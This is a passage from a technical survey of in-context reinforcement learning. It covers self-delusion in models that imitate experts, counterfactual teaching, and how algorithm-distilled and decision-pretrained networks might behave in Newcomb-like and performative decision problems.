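Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, argue that good average performance on new tasks doesn't show that a system can adapt when its earlier evidence goes out of date. They recommend measuring how it recovers after the task changes. An AD network should be judged by whether it recovers as its source algorithm would, which may be slowly. Suppose UCB has pulled one arm 50 times for an average of 0.9, and the arm's payout then drops to 0.1. If the next-best arm averages 0.5, UCB may need up to 50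 more pulls before it switches. A network that switched after three or four would earn more reward, but it would not be imitating UCB.

Researchers can also look inside the network to see how it chooses actions. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer to learn in context on planning tasks modelled on experiments with rodents. The network stored intermediate results of its calculations alongside its memories of past steps, and retrieved them when choosing an action. This strategy matched neither of the standard families of reinforcement learning methods, which either plan with a model of the environment or learn the value of actions without one.

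## Own actions as evidence or as interventions

When a DPT or an AD network runs on a new task, its input includes its own earlier actions. An action in a training record can be evidence about the task, because whoever chose it may have known more than the record shows. The network's own actions provide no such extra information. If the network treats both kinds of action alike, it can use its own guesses as evidence about the task, an error called self-delusion.

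### A prize, a frog and two boxes

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the error with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. We train a model on many recordings of her, each showing which box she opened and what was inside.

The model is a faultless predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once she has opened box 1, it always correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

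Now suppose the model acts in her place. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the program picks one at random, say box 1, and adds the choice to the record. The model again predicts a prize with certainty, because box 1 held the prize in every recording where the expert opened it. The true probability is still 1/2, and the model would make the same error if the program had picked box 2.

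Write θ for the location of the prize, a for the action and o for what the box turns out to contain. A model that treats the action as evidence computes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

A model that treats it as an intervention computes

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The sign ∝ means we rescale the results to add up to 1, and do(a), a notation from the study of causation, means something outside the model set the action. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if the prize were at θ. Before anyone looks inside the box, the factor for o drops out of both formulas. The first then raises the probability of box 1 from 1/2 to 1, and the second leaves it at 1/2. The extra factor belongs in the formula only when the expert chose the box, because the location of the prize has no influence on the program's random choice.

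The second formula still allows learning from results. If the program opens box 1 and finds a frog, the prize must be in box 2. The first formula gives zero for both boxes, because the expert never finds a frog. A trained network would still produce an output in this situation, but its training did not determine which one.

Whether to drop the factor depends on the causal order. If someone put the prize in a box after the program chose it, choosing box 1 would determine where the prize was, and the calculation for an intervention would reflect that. If the boxes had glass lids, the two formulas would agree, because the prize's location would already be known. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect self-delusion to matter little when observations identify the task and a lot when they leave it ambiguous.

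Asking a model for a high score can cause the same error. Some models are trained on records that include the final score, then prompted with a high score to produce the actions that go with it. The model treats the requested score as evidence about the task, for example that the task is easy, although it is only the result someone wants.

### Five arms and a fallible expert

The same problem arises with an expert who makes mistakes and a task that lasts many rounds. Ortega and colleagues use a five-armed bandit, where the best arm pays 1 with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A program then plays 20 rounds without knowing which arm is best, sampling each pull from the model's prediction of what the expert would do next.

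Suppose the first pull is of arm 3, which starts with a probability of 0.20 of being the best. The formulas give these new probabilities:

| How the model treats the pull | If it fails | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| As an intervention | 0.08 | 0.43 |

In the first row, a failure makes arm 3 look *better*. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm, while a failure is only three times as likely if it isn't. Every pull of an arm therefore at least doubles its odds of being the best against each of the others, whatever the result. A bad arm that happens to get a few early pulls can remain the favourite permanently.

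The paper shows three runs of each kind. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one run, pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds in another, and pulled a different wrong arm in 14 rounds in the third. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms first in all three runs, then pulled the best one in eight or nine of the last ten rounds.

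Three runs can only illustrate the point, and these stick to one arm more than the stated numbers predict. An exact imitator of this expert never gives any arm a probability above 60%, so it would be very unlikely to pull the same arm 19 times out of 20. The runs may come from slightly different settings. The case for treating own actions as interventions rests on the formulas, which don't depend on the runs.

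If the expert always takes the best action, sampling from the second formula's predictions is Thompson sampling. Here the expert makes mistakes, which the program also copies, and under broad conditions its behaviour converges to the expert's.

### Counterfactual teaching

The bandit program had a complete model of the expert and the arms, so it could leave out the unwanted factor. A trained network maps records directly to action probabilities, so it has no such factor to remove, and its training has to produce the right probabilities. Ortega and colleagues propose a procedure for this that they call counterfactual teaching.

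1. Draw a task and show it to the expert, but not to the network.
2. Have the network predict the expert's next action.
3. Draw an action from that prediction and carry it out.
4. Ask the expert what she would have done at this point, and score the prediction on her answer using log loss.
5. Add the action from step 3 and its result to the record, discard the expert's answer, and repeat from step 2.

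The name reflects how the network is scored. The loss depends on the probability the network gave to the expert's action, not on the action the program carried out. The network also learns to predict results, and the label for those predictions is the result that occurred.

This works because the action probabilities cancel when we compare how likely a given record is in each task. A record's probability is the product of its action probabilities and its result probabilities. The network is never given the task, so its action probabilities after a given history are the same in every task. The relative probabilities of the tasks therefore depend only on the prior and the results, as in the formula for an intervention. The network minimises its loss by matching the expert's answers, averaged over the tasks in those proportions. With the boxes, half of the training records in which the program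 opened box 1 show a frog, so the network learns that its choice is not evidence about the contents.

Recordings of the expert can't replace her. Suppose a recording shows the expert pulling arm 3, but the program draws arm 5. The recording doesn't show the reward from arm 5, so training can't continue from there. Switching to another recording that starts with arm 5 doesn't help, because the expert probably pulled arm 5 because it was the best arm, so the task is probably a different one. Collecting more recordings doesn't fix this. Ortega and colleagues left learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

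In DAgger, an older method, an expert also labels situations that the student has reached. But DAgger addresses a different problem, that a student's mistakes lead to situations the demonstrations never covered. A student that predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from it. But when the expert knows something hidden from the student, the bias remains no matter how capable the student is or how many demonstrations it has seen.

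### The causal meaning of compliant data

A DPT's training has the same structure as counterfactual teaching. The actions in its records come from random choice or from an algorithm without privileged information about the task. The labels come from a labeller with that information and never enter the records. Unlike in counterfactual teaching, something other than the network usually gathers the records. Lee and colleagues prove that any two compliant sources with the same coverage lead to the same optimal network, so this difference doesn't change the ideal result. Wang and colleagues' method is even closer to counterfactual teaching because it adds best-action labels to records that the network itself produced.

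In causal terms, data are compliant if the task can influence an action only through results in the record. The factor for the action then cancels, and the two formulas give the same answer.

A DPT therefore learns ordinary conditional probabilities, which are also correct for interventions. The network doesn't have to represent that it chose an action itself. If it avoids self-delusion in bandits, that doesn't indicate that it distinguishes causes from evidence, because the people who prepared its data removed the difference.

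Whether actions are treated as evidence or as interventions matters again when the data come from an expert who knows the task. In the two-task example, with data from an expert who pulls the best arm 90% of the time, the network gave arm A a probability of 0.69 even after seeing it fail. That probability is correct if the expert chose the arm. If the same network chose the arms itself, it would give its own pulls the same weight. Each pull of A would multiply the odds in A's favour by 9, and a failure would divide them by only 4, leaving them more than twice as high as before. Pulls of B would raise the odds of B in the same way, so the system would tend to stick with whichever arm it pulled first.

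This explains why Lee and colleagues got a different network, DPT-Exp, when they trained on expert-biased records. In those records, the best of the five arms got about 60% of the pulls on average, close to the share it got from the fallible expert above. They ran DPT-Exp only offline, on records that the same kind of expert had partly gathered, so its inferences were sound. If it had to gather its own records, it would probably be prone to the same error.

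### Commitment within an episode

Theorem 1, the proof that an exact DPT behaves like a posterior sampler, contains one case where the network does treat its own actions as evidence. In tasks with several steps, its own moves in the current episode take the place of the optimal labels it saw in training. After h steps, with D as the dataset from earlier episodes, the network's output therefore reflects these probabilities for each task:

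P(θ | D, current episode) ∝ P(θ | D) × π\*(a₁ | s₁, θ) × … × π\*(a_h | s_h, θ),

where π\*(a | s, θ) is the probability that the optimal policy for task θ takes action a in state s. These are the very factors that treating an action as an intervention would remove. Because of them, a single random step to the left is enough to keep the robot in the corridor going left. The network acts as if the goal were certainly at that end, just as the imitator became certain about its box.

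In the corridor, this produces the right behaviour. A posterior sampler's actions are good evidence about which task it drew, because the draw caused them. Lee and colleagues' proof shows that the formula above gives the probability that the sampler drew each task, given its actions so far. A DPT doesn't draw a task, but it uses the same formula, so it chooses its next action with the same probabilities as the sampler. The formula would be wrong only if it were read as a belief about where the goal is.

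The layout of the input stops this from corrupting what the network learns about the real task. The part for the current episode contains no rewards and only keeps the robot on course. When the episode ends, the same actions move into D together with their rewards. The training datasets were compliant, so the network has learned not to treat the choice of actions in D as evidence in itself. If the robot walked to the left end and found nothing, it starts the next episode by walking right.

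Ortega and colleagues advise treating an action and its intervened version as two different symbols, which a network must learn separately. In this version of the DPT, an action's position in the input shows which of the two it is.

Committing to one direction can waste many steps when episodes are long. If the corridor's goal is ten steps away and an episode lasts 40 steps, a robot that starts off in the wrong direction spends 30 steps waiting at an empty end. A learner that responded to the missing reward could turn round and reach the goal at step 30. Posterior sampling has this weakness, and an exact DPT reproduces it.

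### What algorithm distillation leaves hidden

AD trains a network to predict the action that the source algorithm took next. The network therefore learns to treat earlier actions in the record as evidence about whatever influenced them. The consequences depend on what the record leaves out. The analysis below is based on the training target, not on experiments.

If the source is UCB and the record is complete, the record contains everything that determines the source's next move. If the source learns by gradient descent, its moves also depend on its stage of training, which the network has to infer from the recorded moves. When the trained network runs alone, there is no source and so no true stage, but the inference can still affect the network's moves and become self-fulfilling. A few lucky moves make the record look like that of a more advanced learner, which makes good moves more likely,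 and a few unlucky ones do the reverse.

Shortened histories also hide results, which can cause real self-delusion. If the experimenters keep only one episode in ten, the source may walk straight to a corner because it found the goal there in an episode they removed. A network trained on such histories learns to treat a direct walk as evidence of a goal at its end. If its own random moves resemble such a walk, it can wrongly infer a goal from them too. In Dark Room the error wouldn't last, because one visit without a reward rules out a square. With noisy rewards it could last much longer, as it did in the five-armed bandit.

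Expert distillation, where the network imitates agents that already know the goal, is the extreme case. When such a network starts moving towards some square, its own first steps count as evidence that the goal is there. This may be why its performance did not improve from one episode to the next.

To measure the effect, experimenters could choose an AD network's first few moves at random. If the network then continued in the same direction more often than the results justified, it would be treating those moves as evidence.

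### Actions taken and actions under consideration

Whether a system treats its past actions as interventions or as evidence does not determine whether it follows CDT or EDT. CDT and EDT disagree about how to evaluate an action that the agent has not yet taken, while self-delusion concerns actions it has already taken.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who opens both boxes in Newcomb's problem then expects the opaque box to be empty, because she knows the predictor is reliable. She is treating her past action as evidence, which is consistent with CDT. She only denies that this evidence gave her a reason to choose differently.

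A follower of EDT would not make this mistake in the example of the prize and the frog. She knows that she is choosing blindly, so her choice of box 1 is no evidence about what is inside. Under EDT, she considers what to expect if *she* opens box 1, whereas the deluded model computes what to expect if *the expert* does. The model's mistake is to use a model of someone else's choices, which neither theory recommends.

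A past action is evidence about a hidden fact if that fact influenced the action or if a common cause influenced both. The location of the prize had no influence on a random draw, so the draw is not evidence about the location. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition influenced both the prediction and the choice, so the choice is evidence about the prediction.

CDT and EDT both require an agent to estimate the value of each action and compare the estimates. A DPT has no explicit step of this kind. The network may compare actions internally, but its training target doesn't require it to predict any action's payoff. Its training tasks also didn't require it to distinguish an action's causal value from its evidential value, because the two are equal in an ordinary bandit.

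### Agents that predict their own actions

The disagreement does matter for a system that predicts both its own actions and their results, and uses those predictions to choose. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such systems, which it calls embedded Bayesian agents. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, which has beliefs about its environment, an embedded one has beliefs about "universes", each of which specifies both how the environment behaves and how the agent acts. Evidence about one can therefore be evidence about the other. For example, if another player might be a copy of the agent, the agent's own action is evidence about what that player will do.

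Write w(λ | h) for the agent's belief in universe λ after history h. When the agent considers action a, it updates this belief to

w(λ | h, a) ∝ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h),

where λ(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes a in that universe. This factor plays the same role as P(a | θ) in the example with the boxes. The agent predicts its future rewards using the updated beliefs, does the same for every other action, and picks the action with the highest total. Meulemans and colleagues identify this as action-evidential decision theory, a form of EDT for sequences of choices. A CDT version would skip the update and evaluate every action using w(λ | h).

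They give two reasons for choosing the evidential version. It allows kinds of cooperation that CDT rules out, and it suits current sequence models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. A defender of CDT needn't accept the first reason, since the dispute is about whether cooperating in these cases is rational, and the second reason concerns engineering rather than rationality. They also argue, more philosophically, that interventions suit an agent that stands outside the system it models, but that when the agent is part of that system, an artificial intervention discards real evidence.

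The main example is the prisoner's dilemma against a possible twin. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it.

An evidential agent reasons differently. Suppose it gives probability p to the other player being an exact copy, who will therefore make the same choice. Otherwise, the other player's choice is independent and is to cooperate with probability q. Then

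value of cooperating = 2p + 2(1 − p)q,

value of defecting = p + (1 − p)(1 + 2q).

The difference is 2p − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues apply this to two identical agents that don't know they are identical. They play many rounds, but each cares only about the current one. Both start out defecting, and each round in which their actions match raises the probability they assign to being copies. Suppose this probability starts at 0.1, and the chance that an unrelated player would have matched every action so far halves with each round. The probability is then 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four. Both agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth on.

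Whether the agents ever start cooperating depends on their prior. If 5% of unrelated players would keep defecting for as long as their opponent does, that prior must be at least about 4.8%.

If the other player is unrelated and always defects, the agent cooperates once, loses 1, and learns that it isn't facing a copy. It can correct its mistaken belief because it acts on that belief and sees the result.

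Other mistakes of this kind prevent their own correction. An agent might believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards. It then never tries anything else, so it never learns that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes an embedded agent keep following that policy. Ordinary Bayesian agents can get stuck in similar ways, but treating one's own actions as evidence adds another way for this to happen.

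The theory guarantees accurate predictions in the long run only if the agent's prior gives some probability to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealised agents that meet this condition, but these agents are uncomputable, and the researchers expect practical neural networks to violate it. The theory therefore describes what consistent self-prediction could lead to, but does not establish what a trained network would do.

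### A repeated prisoner's dilemma with trained networks

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tried a practical approximation of such agents, called predictive policy improvement (PPI). It uses a small recurrent network that learns to predict the actions, observations and rewards in its own games. To choose an action, the program

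1. adds each possible action in turn to the history h and has the network simulate the next 15 rounds, including its own later actions,
2. averages the total reward over many simulations to get an estimate Q̂(h, a), and
3. draws an action with probability proportional to p(a | h) × exp(βQ̂(h, a)), where p(a | h) is the network's prediction of its own next action.

The researchers then retrain the network on the new games together with all the earlier ones, and repeat the cycle for 30 phases.

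Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The learning networks played half of their games against each other and half against simple opponents whose chance of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The networks had to infer from play which kind of opponent they faced.

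Across ten training runs, the networks learned to cooperate with each other. Giving them their opponent's identity led to mutual defection instead, as did removing the simple opponents from training.

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to extortion, and they tested this in stages. They first trained a network against only the simple opponents, and it learned to identify an opponent's strategy and adopt a good response within a single game. They then froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, using its tendency to adapt to make it cooperate for the smaller share. When two extorting networks played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect.

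None of this requires evidential reasoning. The same training also produced cooperation with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method that neither predicts its own future actions nor simulates the game. A2C was less stable, though. When two extorting networks trained with it played each other, some runs moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection. In a repeated game, cooperating now can *cause* the other player to cooperate later, so a causal decision theorist may cooperate too. Separating evidential from causal decision theory would require a test with a single round against a copy, where the choice can be evidence about the other player's action but can't influence it.

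PPI could in principle pick up evidential links, for example from its pooled training data, because its simulations condition on the action under consideration. Suppose both networks mostly defected in the early phases and mostly cooperated in later ones. Cooperative moves would then be correlated with cooperative partners in the combined data, partly because both are more common in late games. This would somewhat raise the value of cooperating in PPI's simulations. As in AD, the hidden variable is the stage of training, but here it would affect how PPI compares its options. The A2C results show that cooperation doesn't require such a link, though the link may still have contributed to PPI's cooperation.

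Without the planning step, the sequence model would keep reproducing the play in its data, which at the start consists of 200,000 games between simple random opponents. PPI has neither a DPT's best-action labels nor an AD network's improving source to copy, so it relies on simulated rewards to identify better actions. Each adjustment is slight because Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01, which multiplies the odds of an action that looks 10 points better by only about 1.1. Retraining then teaches the network to predict the adjusted behaviour, and the next phase starts from the retrained network.

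Designers of a planning system must also choose how it predicts the consequences of an action it might not take, a choice that a DPT's designers never had to make explicitly. PPI predicts them by conditioning on the action, as sequence models ordinarily do. A designer who wanted a causal decision theorist would need a way to simulate the action without letting the action change the model's beliefs about the opponent.

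## Where a decision disposition could come from

A DPT or an AD network has no planning step like PPI's, so it can get a decision disposition only from its training or from the program that runs it. For AD, the obvious candidate is the source algorithm, and there is a simple argument that the network inherits that algorithm's disposition.

1. The source algorithm has a disposition, because it ends up choosing in a consistent way when it learns in Newcomb-like problems.
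2. The network copies the source algorithm's behaviour.
3. The copying extends to Newcomb-like problems, although none occurred in training.
4. Therefore, the network has the source algorithm's disposition.

A DPT's disposition could come from the labeller's standard for the best action, the mix of training tasks, or the rule that turns the network's probabilities into actions. A DPT has no source algorithm to copy a disposition from.

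In the AD and DPT experiments described so far, no payoff depended on a prediction of what the network would choose. Researchers have tested simpler learners on problems where payoffs do depend on predictions of the learner's choice, and have proved theorems about those learners, but applying these results to AD and DPT networks is an inference.

### Newcomb's problem as a bandit

Bell and colleagues turn Newcomb's problem into a bandit problem that an agent plays over many rounds. The transparent box holds a payoff of 5, and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. Let p be the probability that the agent's current policy one-boxes. In each round, the predictor reads p and puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p. The agent then samples its action from this policy, and the predictor can't foresee which action it will be.

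One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average, and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| p | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing at every p, but the agent's income rises with p. The best policy always one-boxes.

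### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is best for an agent that follows that policy. Always one-boxing fails, because two-boxing would then pay 15. Any policy that mixes the two actions also fails, because it sometimes one-boxes, which pays 5 less. Always two-boxing passes, because one-boxing would then pay nothing. It is the only ratifiable policy here, and it also has the lowest income.

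The idea comes from ratificationism, the philosophical view that a rational agent never makes a decision if, given that decision, another act would have higher expected utility than the one it takes. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. Bell and colleagues use the idea to predict where learning can stop.

Their main theorem concerns value-based learners, which estimate how much reward follows each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner meets two conditions, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. The probability that it takes an action with the highest estimate must approach 1, and if its policy settles down, its estimates must approach the true averages under that policy. Standard methods such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition if they never entirely stop exploring, use suitable learning rates, and face payoffs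 that change continuously with the policy.

If such a learner settled on one-boxing, its rare trials of two-boxing would yield about 15, its estimate for two-boxing would rise above 10, and it would switch.

The argument depends on continued exploration. A learner that stops trying two-boxing can one-box forever, because it never discovers the extra reward from two-boxing. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove only that all the actions the final policy still takes must yield the same reward, which is true of any policy that always takes the same action.

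Ratifiable policies are sometimes optimal. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will choose and goes there. The traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns 5 on average, which is the best possible result. However, a learner that takes the action it rates highest, except in rare random trials, never chooses evenly, so it cannot settle on a policy.

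Bell and colleagues tested a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. Under the best policy, again the only ratifiable one, the agent goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Learners that chose actions more randomly at first and gradually became less random reliably found this policy if the change was slow enough.

Whether a policy is ratifiable can also depend on what an agent believes about its situation. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent might be the simulation, in which case its one-boxing would cause the real box to be full. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) finds that carefully constructed beliefs of this kind can let a causal decision theorist ratify the policy that is best in advance, but in one of its examples a simpler division of belief between being real and being simulated does not.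 A value-based learner stores only averages of past rewards and has no such beliefs.

### Learners that adjust their policy directly

Bell and colleagues leave open how other kinds of learners would behave, including policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. A3C and PPO, which were used to generate training data for AD, are policy-gradient methods. Research on performative reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes the environment, helps answer this question.

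Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of policy. A performatively stable policy is optimal in the environment it produces, which closely parallels ratifiability. A performatively optimal policy gets the highest reward when the environment's response to the policy is taken into account. In one of their examples, a policy takes action *a* with probability θ, and the resulting rewards are 1/2 − εθ for *a* and 1/2 + εθ for *b*. Always taking *b* is stable and gives an average reward of 0.5. With ε = 0.2, setting θ = 1/4 gives 0.525, because sometimes taking *a* raises the reward for *b*.

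They prove that repeatedly retraining a policy on the environment it has just produced leads to a stable policy, as does repeatedly taking small gradient steps. Both results require the environment to respond smoothly, and both add a penalty to the reward that discourages extreme policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a gap can remain between the stable and the optimal policy. Their algorithm estimates how the return changes with the policy, including the effect of the environment's response. It reaches the optimal policy if the penalty outweighs the environment's shifts strongly enough.

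In Newcomb's problem, the two kinds of gradient point in opposite directions. An ordinary policy-gradient method credits each action with the reward that followed it, and takes no account of how the policy affected the prediction. If the predictor's current probability stays fixed at p₀, a policy p earns

p × 10p₀ + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p₀) = 5 + 10p₀ − 5p,

which falls by 5 for each unit of p. The learner therefore moves towards two-boxing. Once the prediction responds to the policy, income is 5 + 5p, which *rises* by 5 for each unit of p, and a learner that followed this slope would move towards one-boxing.

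*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption of a smooth response for learners based on Hedge, a method that shifts probability towards actions in proportion to the exponential of their past rewards. The result concerns all the policies the learner has used so far, taken together. In a one-state problem, it implies that the best fixed action's average advantage over these policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, when each policy is compared with that action in the environment the policy produced.

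In Newcomb's problem, a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average. Always two-boxing in the environment that this policy produces would earn 5 + 10p, which is 5p more. Learners based on Hedge shrink this advantage to zero on average, so their average p must also go to zero, and they end up two-boxing in nearly every round.

### Source algorithms that never settle

Bell and colleagues' theorem on value-based learners covers only policies that settle, which leaves out UCB, the source algorithm in the bandit experiments of *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. UCB chooses its action deterministically from its record, so a predictor that reads its policy can predict exactly what it will do. UCB therefore gets 10 whenever it one-boxes (p is 1) and 5 whenever it two-boxes (p is 0), so it learns to one-box and tries two-boxing more and more rarely.

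This doesn't contradict the theorem, because every trial of two-boxing is a complete switch of policy and the trials never stop.

Random trials can also lead a learner to one-box most of the time. Suppose a learner that averages the rewards from each action has been one-boxing, and in one round out of a hundred it tries the other action at random. Its average for one-boxing is close to 10. The predictor can't foresee a random trial of two-boxing, so the trial usually pays 15. Two-boxing then has the higher average, and the learner switches to it. The predictor reads the new policy and usually leaves the opaque box empty, so two-boxing pays 5. After a round or two, the average for two-boxing falls back below 10, and the learner returns to one-boxing until the next trial. It one-boxes in about 98% of rounds.

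If the same learner had started out two-boxing, its trials of one-boxing would nearly always have paid nothing, and it would have kept two-boxing. Bell and colleagues prove conditions on how often a learner can take each action in the long run, and those conditions allow both outcomes.

These are calculations from the payoffs, not experimental results, but they weaken the first premise of the inheritance argument. Value-based learners do not all share a single disposition, since what one does in Newcomb's problem can depend on how it explores, whether the predictor can foresee its exploration, and what its early results are.

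### Would the copy inherit it?

If the source algorithm settles on two-boxing, a network that gives the same action probabilities after every possible record will too, because the predictor reads the same p from both. By the same reasoning, a faithful copy of UCB would one-box.

Real copies are only approximate. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, prove that transformers can approximate a broad class of interactive learning algorithms, and their experiments show that transformers can learn to carry out three of them by imitation. They also bound the effect of copying errors on return in ordinary tasks. If the copy's action probabilities are within a total variation distance of ε from the original's after every permitted history, its expected return over H steps differs from the original's by at most B × H × ε, where B is the highest possible return.

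The requirement to be accurate after *every* permitted history is demanding. Wu and colleagues warn that ordinary runs may miss the histories where candidate algorithms would act differently, so they search for those histories before testing a network. They then find out which candidate the network matches most closely.

Newcomb's problem can produce histories that ordinary bandits almost never produce. Suppose an agent pulls the two-boxing arm a hundred times. The first ten pulls, at p = 1/2, pay 15 five times and 5 five times, and the next ninety, with p near 0, all pay 5. In an ordinary bandit, the five payouts of 15 would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the hundred pulls, so the chance that all five fall in the first ten is about one in 300,000. A network trained on ordinary bandits would probably never have seen such a history, so its training loss barely constrains how it responds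 to one.

Even small copying errors can matter when a predictor reads the policy. Suppose a copy of UCB gives the action UCB would choose a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. When that action is one-boxing, an accidental two-boxing gets an average reward of 14, while UCB's own trials of two-boxing get 5. These accidents raise the copy's average reward for two-boxing above 5. The copy then behaves like the learner with random trials, and switches to two-boxing for a while whenever that average gets too high.

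A training set can include environments that react to the agent. In *Transformers as Game Players* (2024), transformers learn to play competitive games in context by imitating V-learning, an algorithm designed for games. This is evidence that a network can copy how an algorithm behaves against other players when its training data include that behaviour. It is weaker evidence that a network trained to copy an algorithm on fixed bandits would also behave like that algorithm when a predictor is involved.

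The missing experiment would be easy to run with AD, because the network outputs p. A program could read p before sampling the action, fill the opaque box accordingly, and run the source algorithm on the same problem for comparison.

### When the predictor forecasts the action

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, a predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy. If the boxes are the same as before and the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever action the agent takes, one-boxing averages 0.9 × 10 = 9 and two-boxing averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. These averages don't depend on p, so this is an ordinary bandit, as Bell and colleagues point out. A learner that chooses by average reward will one-box.

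Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this kind of problem. An underwater robot decides whether to repair an oil leak, which corresponds to one-boxing. Repairing costs 2,000 if the prediction was right and 4,000 if it was wrong. Not repairing costs 3,000 if the prediction was right and 1,000 if it was wrong. The expected costs are equal at an accuracy of 0.75. (The boxes above have the same threshold.)

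Two learners ran for 10,000 rounds, with results averaged over 50 runs. One used SARSA and the other averaged its payouts. Both learned not to repair when accuracy was low and to repair when it was high. Near an accuracy of 0.75, SARSA's choices looked random, which is reasonable when the two actions are almost equally good.

In a related prisoner's dilemma between two robots, the learners chose not to repair when each received only its own payoff, and to repair when each received the sum of both payoffs. The same algorithms learned opposite behaviour because the experimenters had changed the reward.

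Oesterheld (2018) proves in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that an agent facing a series of similar Newcomb-like problems ends up acting as EDT recommends if it always does what high rewards have followed in the past. This is compatible with Bell and colleagues' theorem, under which a learner can settle only on two-boxing, because the two results involve different predictors. When the predictor predicts actions, rewards that follow one-boxing come mostly from full boxes. If it predicts policies instead, the action the agent draws is no extra evidence about the opaque box, which is equally likely to be full either way.

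A learner could instead assign values to whole policies. If it tried p = 0.1 for many rounds and then p = 0.9 for many rounds, it would average 5.5 and then 9.5 per round, and would prefer the policy that mostly one-boxes. Bell and colleagues say that methods that learn a policy's value directly might avoid their result, though they don't know how practical these methods would be.

A source algorithm can therefore one-box in one version of the problem and two-box in another without changing its learning rule, so calling it a CDT or an EDT algorithm would describe only some of its choices.

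### What counts as the best action?

A DPT is trained to predict the optimal action. In an ordinary bandit, "optimal action" has one clear meaning, because the arm with the highest average reward is also the one the best policy always pulls.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has the higher average reward for any given policy, but the policy with the highest expected reward always one-boxes. A labeller who looks up the action with the higher average reward would write "two-boxing" on every example, while one who looks up what the best policy does would write "one-boxing". Both could reasonably claim to supply optimal actions. More data or a better network could not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what the target should be.

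When the optimal action is unknown, Lee and colleagues suggest finding it by running a reinforcement-learning algorithm with good regret guarantees on each training task. A DPT trained this way would have something close to a source algorithm, although it would copy only the algorithm's final behavior, not its learning process. In Newcomb's problem, PPO would probably produce two-boxing labels because it follows the ordinary policy gradient, whereas UCB would produce one-boxing labels if the predictor could foresee its choices. Both inferences rest on the calculations above.

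### The mix of tasks and the rule for acting

Adding Newcomb's problem to the training tasks, with one-boxing as the label, would not be enough to make a DPT one-box. If a program gathers the records by choosing between one-boxing and two-boxing with equal probability, one-boxing pays 0 or 10 equally often, and two-boxing pays 5 or 15 equally often. An ordinary two-armed bandit with these payoffs would produce the same records, but with two-boxing as the label.

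An exact DPT would split its probability between the labels in proportion to how common each task was. If 10% of the training examples with such records came from Newcomb's problem, it would one-box with probability 0.1, and more data gathered at p = 1/2 would not change this. To tell the two tasks apart, it would need to learn how payouts change with the policy, so its training data would have to include records gathered at many values of p.

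The rule for choosing an action also affects what the predictor forecasts. Suppose a trained network gives one-boxing a probability of 0.4. If the program samples its action, p is 0.4 and the system earns 7 per round on average. If the program always takes the likelier action, p is 0, the system two-boxes, and it earns 5. A network that gave one-boxing a probability of 0.6 would earn 8 on average by sampling and 10 by always taking the likelier action.

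In Death in Damascus, sampling an action is clearly better than always taking the most probable one. Labels drawn from the best policy would be split evenly between the two cities, so an exact DPT would learn to give each a probability of 1/2. A program that sampled from these probabilities would earn 5 on average. A program that always took the most probable action, breaking ties in a fixed way, would be completely predictable and earn nothing. Both systems use the same network weights, so the disposition belongs to the network and the program together.

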